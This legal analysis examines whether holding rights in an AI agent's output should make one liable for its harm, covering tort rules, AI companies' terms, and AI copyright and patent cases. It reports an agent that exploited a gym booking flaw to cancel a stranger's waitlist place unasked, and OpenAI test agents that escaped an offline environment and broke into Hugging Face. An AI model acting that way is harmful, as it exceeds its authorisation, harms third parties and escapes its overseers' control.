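# Should whoever owns an AI agent's output also be liable for the harm it causes?

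## The question, the parties and two cases from 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks for someone, such as booking a class, buying a spare part or reorganising a folder of files. AI companies' standard contracts give the customer whatever legal rights exist in what the agent produces, and also make the customer answerable for what the agent does. The pairing claim is that whoever holds rights over an agent's outputs should also be liable for the harm the agent causes.

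The view that whoever owns an agent's output should also be liable for its harm is appealing when one person has one machine. Someone who keeps everything a machine makes can hardly expect a neighbour to pay for what it breaks. But with AI agents, several companies usually stand between the person who wants a task done and the stranger harmed when it goes wrong, and the contract binds only some of these parties.

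### The parties, and the difference between an output and an action

The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer is a business that builds the model into a product or uses it in its own operations, as an airline might with an agent that handles refunds. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the developer or the user about the agent. Other companies may also be involved, such as a cloud company that hosts the model and another firm that customises it. Open models make liability even harder to allocate, as Axios noted in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

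The claim that ownership and liability should go together is hardest to defend when third parties are harmed, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Even if a user promises to carry all the risk, a stranger keeps the right to sue the developer, and the promise can only shift money between the user and the developer.

An agent's outputs are the things it produces, such as text, code, images and designs. Its actions are what it does in the world, such as making a purchase, cancelling a booking or changing a system. The distinction is sometimes unclear (a drafted email is an output, and sending it is an action), but it matters because only outputs can be owned. A firm can hold the copyright in a report, for example, but not in the cancellation of a booking. Taken literally, the claim that whoever owns the output should also be liable uses rights in outputs to decide who pays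 for harm that often comes from actions.

### How the law assigns and divides a loss

Suppose an accounting firm uses a bookkeeping agent that a software company has built on a developer's model. The agent wipes a supplier's order records, and the supplier loses $100,000. The firm is the user, the software company is the deployer, and the supplier is the third party.

Under negligence, the supplier has to show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. For example, the software company might have let the agent delete records without asking anyone to confirm. Under strict liability, the supplier doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the defendant's product or activity caused harm of a kind the rule covers. Courts have long applied strict liability to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and product liability law applies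 a version of it to defective goods.

It is still disputed which of these governs AI agents. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all of these are still forming. Anat Lior of Drexel University was more hopeful for plaintiffs, saying that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software.

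Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that someone else committed. For example, an employer pays for harm caused by an employee's careless driving on the job, even if the employer was not careless. Software is not a person who can commit a wrong, so extending this rule to AI agents raises difficulties in agency law, the law of people who act for others.

Other rules settle how much each liable party pays. Comparative fault divides damages by share of blame. A court might assign 60% to the software company, 30% to the developer and 10% to the accounting firm. It might also assign a share to the supplier for keeping no backups, and reduce the award to match. Under the first split, if the software company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay, a supplier who can collect only each defendant's own share gets $40,000 of the $100,000. Joint and several liability lets the supplier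 collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, who must then seek the others' shares from them, so the developer could end up paying everything despite having only 30% of the blame. US states differ on when they allow this.

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal claims. If the accounting firm has indemnified the developer, the supplier can still sue the developer and win, and the developer then passes the bill to the firm. The developer may still bear the loss if the user cannot pay, even when the contract puts the entire risk on the user.

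Lawyers disagree about whether these rules can cope with agents. Herbosch (2025) reports in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars think they cannot, because AI models are opaque and unpredictable. Herbosch calls this position technological exceptionalism. In Singapore, the government body IMDA published the views of an expert group. Most members thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases, with some adaptation, but they also saw that a consumer would find it hard in practice to prove a claim against a long chain of companies. The group had particular difficulty with cases where everyone took the relevant safeguards and the agent still caused harm. In those cases, negligence leaves the loss with the victim, while strict liability moves it to someone else.

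### Three versions of the pairing claim

People who say that ownership and liability should go together can mean quite different things.

- **The owner alone is liable.** The accounting firm holds the rights in the ledgers its agent produced, so it pays the supplier the full $100,000, and the supplier has no claim against the developer or the software company.
- **The owner is liable along with others.** Holding the rights is a reason to add the accounting firm to the list of defendants. The other companies stay on the list, and a rule such as comparative fault divides the bill.
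- **Whoever is liable should share in the value.** Here the reasoning runs from liability to benefit. If the law makes the developer pay for harm, the developer should get some of what the agent earns, through a higher price, a royalty or a licence to use the outputs.

Sole liability for the owner is by far the hardest of these to justify. Ownership would have to matter so much that a careless developer escaped the supplier's claim entirely. Shared liability is easier to justify, but it still needs a reason why ownership, rather than control over the agent or profit from it, should make anyone liable. One way to test this is to change who owns the output, hold everything else fixed, and ask whether liability should shift.

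### The Melbourne gym booking

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man it called Andrew, who had grown tired of booking his gym classes and had an AI agent do it. CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026) places him in Melbourne. He used OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and connected it to Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic does not make OpenClaw, which works with whichever model its user chooses.

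The agent found that the booking system would accept reservations months further ahead than the gym allowed and would let it cancel other people's places. Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, and the agent removed the stranger at the top, which moved Andrew up to third. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but the system blocked it from adding another customer back. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them what happened.

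Reports differ on whether Andrew asked to move up the list before or after the agent removed someone from it. In The Next Web's account, which draws on the ABC's, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, and it replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place while testing what the system would permit. Axios, in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, and the Australian Computer Society (ACS) both put the request before the removal. The Next Web's version is probably the better reading, because the agent told Andrew, in a message quoted in the press, that he had moved up "already", though a single word in a chat message is thin evidence. In both versions, he did not ask the agent to remove anybody. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, said he had not explicitly approved the removal.

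The order of events matters for negligence. If Andrew had asked only for bookings, it is hard to say that he should have foreseen a stranger losing a place. If he had already asked to jump the queue, he had requested something that could only come at other people's expense. The security researcher Florian Roth made roughly this argument against him, pointing out that the system had no legitimate feature for moving to first place. Engadget took the other side and wondered whether customers must now ask for a gym class "without any hacking". The Australian Signals Directorate used the episode to advise individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions. A court might one day treat such advice as evidence of what a careful user does, but the agency published it only after the event.

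Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC who might be responsible for the removal: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, and the operator of the vulnerable system. In this case, that means at least five parties. Andrew set the task. OpenClaw's programmers built the framework that let a model act on his accounts. Anthropic trained the model that chose the cancellation. The company behind the booking software failed to check whether a person cancelling a place held it, and the gym used that software to run its classes. No business clearly fits the role of deployer, since Andrew assembled the agent himself.

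Delaney thinks the answer depends on what the user authorised, which risks anyone could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will be liable in many cases for what their agents do. That advice does not settle whether a man booking his own exercise class is liable, because he is not an organisation.

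Andrew gained one place in a queue, while the stranger lost the front place and would have to start again from the back. The people in second and third place also moved up one place, the same benefit Andrew got, and nobody would hold them liable for it. Andrew differs from them because he chose the agent and gave it a task.

Ownership of the output helps even less in deciding who is liable. The agent's outputs were some messages and, later, an email that Andrew approved, reporting the flaw to the booking software's maker. A contract assigning the copyright in these to Anthropic would not have weakened the stranger's case against Andrew or strengthened the case against Anthropic. An OECD incident entry with a machine-written summary, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), calls Andrew the agent's "owner". He owned neither Claude nor the waitlist.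 The word is natural in everyday speech, but it hides his real connection to the harm, which was the instruction he gave.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The other case involved no customer. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the agents escaped from a test environment that should have had no internet connection. According to the California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

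OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and Hugging Face was the third party. Contract terms that make users responsible for an agent's behaviour therefore applied to nobody. Every version of the pairing claim would make OpenAI liable, so the case cannot show whether an owner should be liable alone or with others. It does show that pairing rights and liability in customer contracts leaves out harm that occurs before a product has customers. Signing away its rights in the test results would not have helped OpenAI, since the complaints against it concern how it ran the test.

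On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including everything on earlier incidents and on staff concerns about safeguards, and warned of court sanctions if it failed to do so. They also told it to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests of this type until it could show that it controlled them. The letter alleged possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy law, but it did not start a lawsuit.

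California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought the first lawsuit, suing OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime statute in a complaint dated 29 September. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

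The nonprofit's case relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, and it bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no liability of its own, and the plaintiff still has to prove that OpenAI broke the law. But California's legislature has sorted the parties by what each of them did with the AI, and the quoted words don't mention who owns the output. If the gym case arose in California, neither Andrew nor Anthropic could use the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

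California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large, and for unfair competition, on the ground that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

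California is seeking an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and disgorgement, which is an order to hand over profits made through wrongdoing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. Disgorgement links benefit to liability in the opposite way from the idea that a liable party should share in the value, because it makes a company give up its gains when it is found liable.

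These remedies would punish OpenAI and change its conduct, but Hugging Face, which is not the plaintiff in either suit, would receive no damages from them. By early December 2026, neither case had produced a reported ruling or settlement.

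## What AI companies' terms give users and require of them

No customer contract covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but an ordinary subscriber whose agent causes harm has already agreed to one. In its standard contract, an AI company typically gives the user both the rights in the output and responsibility for it. The company also declines to promise that the service will work, limits what it will pay the user if things go wrong, and may require the user to cover its losses if someone else sues the company.

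OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both follow this pattern for individual customers in the US. They differ most on what the user is responsible for and who must cover the company's losses.

### Rights in the output

OpenAI tells users that they own the output and assigns them its "right, title, and interest, if any". Anthropic also assigns users its interest in outputs, "if any", but does not state that users own them. Both companies transfer whatever rights they have without promising that they have any. If copyright law does not protect a machine-written report, the user has no copyright to enforce against a competitor who copies it.

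The user doesn't get all the value of the output either. OpenAI forbids users to develop competing models with it. OpenAI and Anthropic may both train their models on a consumer's conversations unless the consumer opts out, and even then Anthropic trains on conversations it flags for safety review. The developer therefore still benefits from output it has assigned to the user, which complicates any argument that the user should pay for harm because the user benefits.

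Anthropic also assigns outputs to users "subject to your compliance" with its terms, one of which forbids using the service to gain unauthorised access to a system. Suppose an agent in California cancelled a stranger's gym booking, as Andrew's did in Melbourne. Anthropic could argue that the user had broken this rule and so had no right to the outputs. The user would still be responsible for the cancellation, because Anthropic puts no such condition on responsibility for actions. On this reading, a user could lose the right to an agent's outputs in some cases where they are still responsible for the harm it does.

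### Responsibility for content and actions

OpenAI makes users responsible for "Content", which covers both input and output, so the user is responsible for the same material they own. In April 2026, xAI's *Terms of Service* for its Grok chatbot linked ownership and liability more directly, by stating that users owned their content and requiring them to "accept liability" for it. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) replaced those terms in October.

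Anthropic's terms divide rights and responsibilities differently from OpenAI's. They make users responsible for their inputs and for "all Actions", which include manipulating software, processing data and interacting with other systems. That sentence doesn't mention outputs. Users get rights in the outputs but are responsible for the actions, so their responsibility is broader than their rights. In practice the difference is smaller than it looks, because both companies also make users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

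OpenAI has since written a clause specifically for agents. It sells personal agents called dots, which it extended to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The agent clause dates from 30 September, according to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of changes to companies' terms. The clause is in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a supplement that overrides the general terms where they conflict. Under the clause, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and they are "responsible for actions [dots] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, and review the agent's actions and communications.

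A user could dispute how far "on your behalf" extends, and the wording doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's definition of actions contains the same phrase. Andrew never asked his agent to remove anyone from the waitlist, so a user in his position could argue that the removal wasn't on his behalf. The company would answer that the agent was carrying out his task and that he moved up the queue.

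The duty to supervise is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advertising, which describes dots as proactive assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". A user can set limits for such an agent in advance, but can hardly give clear instructions for a task the agent thought of itself. The more initiative the agent takes, the more the user's responsibility depends on those limits and on reviewing the agent's actions afterward.

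Users are responsible for purchases their agents make, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. This is easy to defend at present. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase and keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes. The user sees the items and the total, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. But Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI eventually wants the agents to have more control. If the company drops the check but keeps these terms, users will be responsible for purchases they never saw.

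Other companies have similar clauses. In its October 2025 terms for the Copilot assistant, Microsoft (2025) made users "solely responsible" for the actions they request and for "any results or consequences". Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* make business customers solely responsible for supervising agents and for everything the agents do. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it made people who connect an agent there solely responsible for the agent's actions and omissions, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

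### The disclaimer and the cap

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their services "as is", meaning without a warranty, or promise about quality. Anthropic applies this to actions too, warning that they may not "operate as you intended", and tells users not to rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy. A user can follow that advice with a report by checking it before sending it to anyone. But an action has often already happened by the time the user can check it, and it can't always be undone. Andrew's agent, for example, couldn't put the stranger back on the list.

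Microsoft's 2025 terms described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", even though they also covered shopping and automated tasks. Microsoft has since removed the line, as Collab365's *Microsoft drops entertainment warning from Copilot terms of service* reported.

The companies also limit how much they will pay a user. OpenAI's limit is $100 or the fees the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the same formula with six months of fees. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the limit is $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic. A free user could claim at most $100 from either.

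Users couldn't recover many losses even up to these amounts. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits and lost data. Anthropic excludes direct losses too, so its cap would matter only if a court refused to enforce the full exclusion. Neither company's consumer terms limit what the user might owe.

### Who indemnifies the company

OpenAI requires an indemnity only from a user that is "a business or organization". Anthropic requires every user on its US terms to cover claims and legal fees arising from their use of the service, its outputs or its actions, even if the user did nothing wrong. Anthropic can also take over the defence, and the user must cooperate. Microsoft's 2025 terms required an indemnity from every Copilot user, and TechRound quotes a similar clause from xAI.

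Whether a user counts as a business can therefore matter a great deal at OpenAI, and an individual could become one without noticing. OpenAI suggests using a dot to start a "side hustle" and then to keep finding leads as the business grows. Someone who does this on a personal subscription may at some point have taken on the indemnity.

### What business customers receive

Larger customers get an indemnity from the developer that consumers don't. Under OpenAI's May 2025 *Services Agreement*, the customer owns all output and is solely responsible for how it uses it, but OpenAI promises to cover claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's service terms extend this promise to output for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and of its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI has agreed not to cap this protection for output.

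OpenAI makes many exceptions. It won't pay if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored or switched off OpenAI's filtering or citation tools, modified the output, or combined it with another company's product. It also won't pay for trademark claims over output used in trade, or for claims over features still in testing. If an agent edits its own draft using another company's software, it could be unclear whether the customer is still protected.

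A customer owns the marketing image it generates, but under the output indemnity OpenAI pays if the image infringes a photographer's copyright. This counts against the view that ownership and liability naturally go together, since a developer chose to separate them in its own contract. But the indemnity covers only intellectual property, so OpenAI owes nothing under it if the customer's agent wipes a supplier's records.

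The customer may instead owe the AI company money. OpenAI requires business customers to indemnify it for claims related to any application they build on its services. If OpenAI were the developer in the earlier bookkeeping example, the software company would have to reimburse OpenAI for what it paid the supplier. The agreement limits each side's general liability to 12 months of fees, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities. A software company that pays OpenAI $30,000 a year could therefore owe it the full $100,000.

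Loyal Agents, a project that compares providers' terms, points out that a deployer selling agents can accept limited duties to its customers even if the developer accepts none. The deployer would then bear the extra liability itself.

### Who pays for a $50,000 loss

Suppose a subscriber in the US has paid $20 a month for a year. She asks her agent to cancel an old reservation at an event hall, and the agent also cancels a stranger's trade fair, which costs the stranger $50,000. Assume a court finds both her and the developer careless and lets the stranger collect the whole sum from either.

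If the stranger collects $50,000 from the subscriber, the subscriber might try to recover it from the developer under her contract. OpenAI would owe her at most $240 and Anthropic at most $120, and either might owe nothing if the court decides that the contract excludes this type of loss. She would have to bear at least $49,760 herself.

The stranger may prefer to sue the developer, which has more money. The cap doesn't protect the developer, because the stranger never agreed to the contract. The parties to a contract can sometimes give an outsider a benefit, as OpenAI and Anthropic do by extending their liability limits to their suppliers, but they can't take away an outsider's right to sue. The stranger can also go straight to court, whereas OpenAI's customers agree to take disputes to private arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days, and not to join class actions.

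If Anthropic paid the stranger $50,000, it could demand that amount plus its legal fees from the subscriber under her indemnity. The demand would be more than 400 times the most Anthropic would owe her. OpenAI could make the same demand only if she were a business. Otherwise it would have to rely on ordinary rules for dividing a loss between wrongdoers, or argue that she broke her promise to supervise the agent. That promise could also count against OpenAI, because requiring it shows that OpenAI knows the agent may go wrong.

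If the subscriber has only $5,000, Anthropic recovers that and bears the other $45,000 itself.

### What consumer law allows

Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate isn't binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. A company would struggle to defend terms that limit its own liability to $120 but leave the customer's unlimited. Courts must strike out an unfair term entirely instead of reducing it to something fair, which gives companies a reason not to ask for too much.

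OpenAI and Anthropic offer European consumers milder terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the EEA and Switzerland are separate from its US terms.

| Terms for individual consumers | Limit on what the company owes the user | Does the user indemnify the company? |
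|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | No |
| OpenAI, Europe | No fixed sum | No |
| Anthropic, US | $100 or 6 months' fees, whichever is greater | Yes |
| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | €100 or 6 months' fees, whichever is greater, with exceptions | No |

Anthropic's European cap doesn't apply to death or injury caused by its negligence, to fraud, or to anything else for which the law forbids a limit. A subscriber in Lyon is still responsible for "all Actions", but she hasn't promised to reimburse Anthropic whenever a stranger sues it. Anthropic does warn subscribers that they may have to cover its losses if it ends their access over a serious breach. The stranger's claim against Anthropic doesn't depend on any of these terms, but without the indemnity Anthropic is more likely to bear the cost of that claim itself.

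The UK applies a similar fairness test under its Consumer Rights Act 2015. The Act also stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, or contracting out of its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care" in its European terms but offers the service "as is" in its US terms.

These protections are for consumers. When Europeans use ChatGPT commercially, an OpenAI addendum applies the US liability cap and California law, and businesses must indemnify OpenAI. A freelance designer in Manchester could have consumer protection when an agent books her holiday but lose much of it when the same agent emails a client.

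US consumers depend more on state law, and the results are harder to predict. Courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which usually means the customer had no real choice and the term is extremely one-sided. Massachusetts doesn't let sellers disclaim the basic warranties that the law implies in sales of consumer goods, though it is unclear whether an AI subscription counts as goods. California, whose law governs OpenAI's US terms, voids contracts that excuse a party from its own fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. The state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that this also rules out a cap on damages for wilful injury. A cap on damages for ordinary carelessness is more likely to survive. Some proposed US legislation would void certain indemnities and liability limits outright.

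Courts in many states also hesitate to make one party pay for the other's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. Anthropic names its own negligence in limiting its liability, but the only negligence it mentions in the indemnity it asks of users is their own gross negligence. The subscriber whose agent cancelled the trade fair could argue that she agreed to pay for her own carelessness but not for Anthropic's.

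## What the law lets a user own, and who answers for infringing output

The assignment clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms can transfer only rights that already exist. If an agent designs a poster for a user, the clause stops the developer from claiming it. But a rival business that copies the poster never signed the contract, so the user needs a right under copyright law to stop the copying.

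### Human authorship in the US

US copyright law protects "original works of authorship", and courts have consistently held that only a human can be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this with an image generated by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, Thaler's 2019 application to the US Copyright Office listed the machine as the sole author and himself as just the owner. The Office refused to register the image. In 2025 a federal appeals court agreed, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

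The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026, though it could still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026). For now, building, owning and running a machine does not by itself give a person in the US copyright in what it makes.

Thaler said the machine had worked autonomously, whereas most users contribute at least the prompts. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a U.S. Copyright Office report that drew on more than 10,000 public comments, concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output of current systems to make them its authors. Users can still own what they add themselves, such as creative edits to an image or the arrangement of several images in a book.

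Jason Allen is challenging that position in a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to produce a set of pictures, chose his favourite, and revised it with Photoshop and software that enlarges images. He then applied to register the whole picture. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to register his edits if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had made, and he refused. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen supplied ideas while Midjourney determined how the picture looked, and that no amount of effort on the prompts changes this. It adds that the Office has registered thousands of works made with AI. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision by the end of September, but no ruling had been reported as of early December 2026.

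Agents make authorship harder to establish than image generators do. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that researches a report. The user decides what the report is for, but the agent picks the sources, decides which to believe and structures the text. Once the user has worked this material into a longer document, it may be impossible to say who contributed what. Mukherjee and Chang would give the copyright to the human who directs the work, without trying to separate the contributions.

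That rule would be simpler to apply than the present one, but it would also let someone with a thousand agents claim a vast quantity of text without writing any of it. For harm, Mukherjee and Chang instead favour strict or no-fault liability at the level of an enterprise or a sector. Their proposals could therefore give a user the copyright but make someone else liable for an accident.

### The UK and China

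UK law has protected computer-generated works with no human author since 1988. The law treats the author as whoever makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", a phrase from the statute quoted in Mondaq's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*. A user who gives an agent a task could claim to have made those arrangements, but so could the developer who trained the model. Few people have relied on the provision, so the courts have had little chance to decide between them. Copyright also requires originality, and there is some doubt about whether a work with no human author can be original.

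Parliament may repeal this provision. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, proposes removing protection for wholly computer-generated works and keeping it for works that people create with AI assistance. The IPKat's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* describes the plan more cautiously, as a continuing review with a preference for removal. Until the law changes, a user in the UK may own a machine-written report that a user in the US could not.

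Chinese courts have protected some AI-generated works by treating the person who wrote the prompts as the author. In the best-known case, from November 2023, a blogger had published a picture of a young woman that a user named Li made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, without Li's permission. The Beijing Internet Court found that Li's choice of prompts and settings reflected personal aesthetic judgment, and it ordered the blogger to pay 500 yuan (about $70). But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer couldn't show enough creative input. Both courts examined the user's contribution, much as the US Copyright Office does, but the Beijing court accepted prompts and settings as authorship.

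### Patents

Under US patent law, only people can be inventors, but a person can patent an invention made with an AI's help, according to *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* in Communications of the ACM. An engineer who conceives a new valve and has an agent test variations of it can apply for a patent. If the agent conceived the valve alone, nobody qualifies as the inventor, and competitors can build it once they learn how it works.

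Thaler also applied for patents, naming another of his AI systems as the inventor, and a US appeals court rejected his application in 2022. In the UK, he argued that he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2023. It would not extend to inventions the kind of reasoning that applies to physical property, under which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf.

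### What an agent can bring its user without copyright

Contract and agency law, rather than copyright, determine who is entitled to much of what agents produce for their users. Suppose a wholesaler's agent buys 1,000 spare parts at $8 each and resells them at $10. The wholesaler makes $2,000 before other costs, whether or not anyone could copyright the agent's emails to the buyers. Contract and agency law also cover a hotel booking, a refund or a discount the agent negotiates with a supplier.

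Confidential code can also be valuable without copyright. If an agent writes a retailer's pricing software, the retailer may be unable to claim copyright in it but can still keep it secret. Trade secret law protects valuable information that a firm takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, and it doesn't require a human author.

Trade secret protection is easy to lose. Craig Auge, a lawyer quoted by Communications of the ACM, warns that a company that puts a trade secret into a public AI tool has probably given it away. Samsung banned its employees from using such tools in 2023 after engineers entered proprietary source code into ChatGPT. Trade secret law also does not stop a competitor from independently producing the same software, perhaps by giving the same task to the same agent.

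These examples show that the pairing claim is ambiguous, because "owner" can mean either the copyright holder or whoever gains from the agent's work. Many outputs have no copyright holder, so a rule that made only the holder liable would leave a stranger injured by one of them with nobody to sue. The wholesaler is clearly an owner in the second sense, but the reason for making it pay is then its profit, and copyright is irrelevant.

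### When the output copies someone else's work

The questions of ownership and liability overlap most directly when an agent's output infringes someone's copyright. Suppose a café owner in Chicago asks an agent to design a poster, and the agent produces a close copy of a photographer's picture that she has never seen. She prints 500 posters and puts them up around the city.

Direct infringement means doing something that only the copyright holder may do, such as copying a work or distributing copies. The café owner has probably infringed directly by printing and distributing the posters. In the US, not knowing about the photograph is no defence, although it could reduce the damages. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

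Users have already faced claims of this type. A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette, alleging that it had used AI to make book covers derived from his art. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claims in July 2026 because the artist hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

The photographer might also sue the developer, arguing that it infringed directly when its model generated the picture. Alternatively, the photographer could argue that the café owner infringed and that the developer is liable for it, either as a contributor or vicariously. Contributory liability applies to someone who helps another person infringe. Vicarious liability in copyright applies to someone who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer.

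Vicarious liability is the closest copyright law comes to the idea that whoever benefits should pay, but it also requires control, and it doesn't depend on who owns the infringing copy. A landlord who collects a fixed rent from a record shop, for example, profits in a loose sense from the shop's business but doesn't control which records it sells.

### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a company liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices linking subscribers' accounts to infringement. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying. Cox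 replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable as a contributor only if it intended customers to use the service for infringement. A copyright holder can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Showing that the provider knew about the infringement and failed to stop it isn't enough.

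Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority appears to have rejected an older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She warned that a provider could now sell a connection to a customer who admits that another company cut him off for piracy.

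The jury had also found Cox vicariously liable. The appeals court overturned that finding because Cox didn't profit directly from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review the point.

Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* discusses the ruling's potential implications for generative AI. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so the photographer would probably need evidence that the developer encouraged copying. Vicarious liability looks slightly more promising for her claim because a developer can filter requests and outputs, whereas the Court stressed that internet providers can't directly control what their customers do. But the café owner pays the same $20 a month whether or not her poster copies anyone, so it would be hard to show the developer profited directly from the infringement.

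*Cox* may matter less if a court decides that the developer infringed directly. Cox only carried files its subscribers had chosen to share, whereas the developer's model produced the copy and the café owner supplied no photograph.

### Courts that held the AI company responsible

A German court has rejected the argument that users alone are responsible for what a chatbot writes. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known songwriters when users asked for them. OpenAI argued that users produce the output and are responsible for it, according to SpaceDaily. The Regional Court of Munich disagreed on 11 November 2025, saying in a statement that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025).

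Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons for holding OpenAI liable, which all concern control. The OpenAI companies operated the models, used the lyrics as training data and determined how the models were built. The users typed only simple prompts, and the models generated the specific text. OpenAI's terms assign output to users and make them responsible for it, but GEMA hadn't agreed to those terms.

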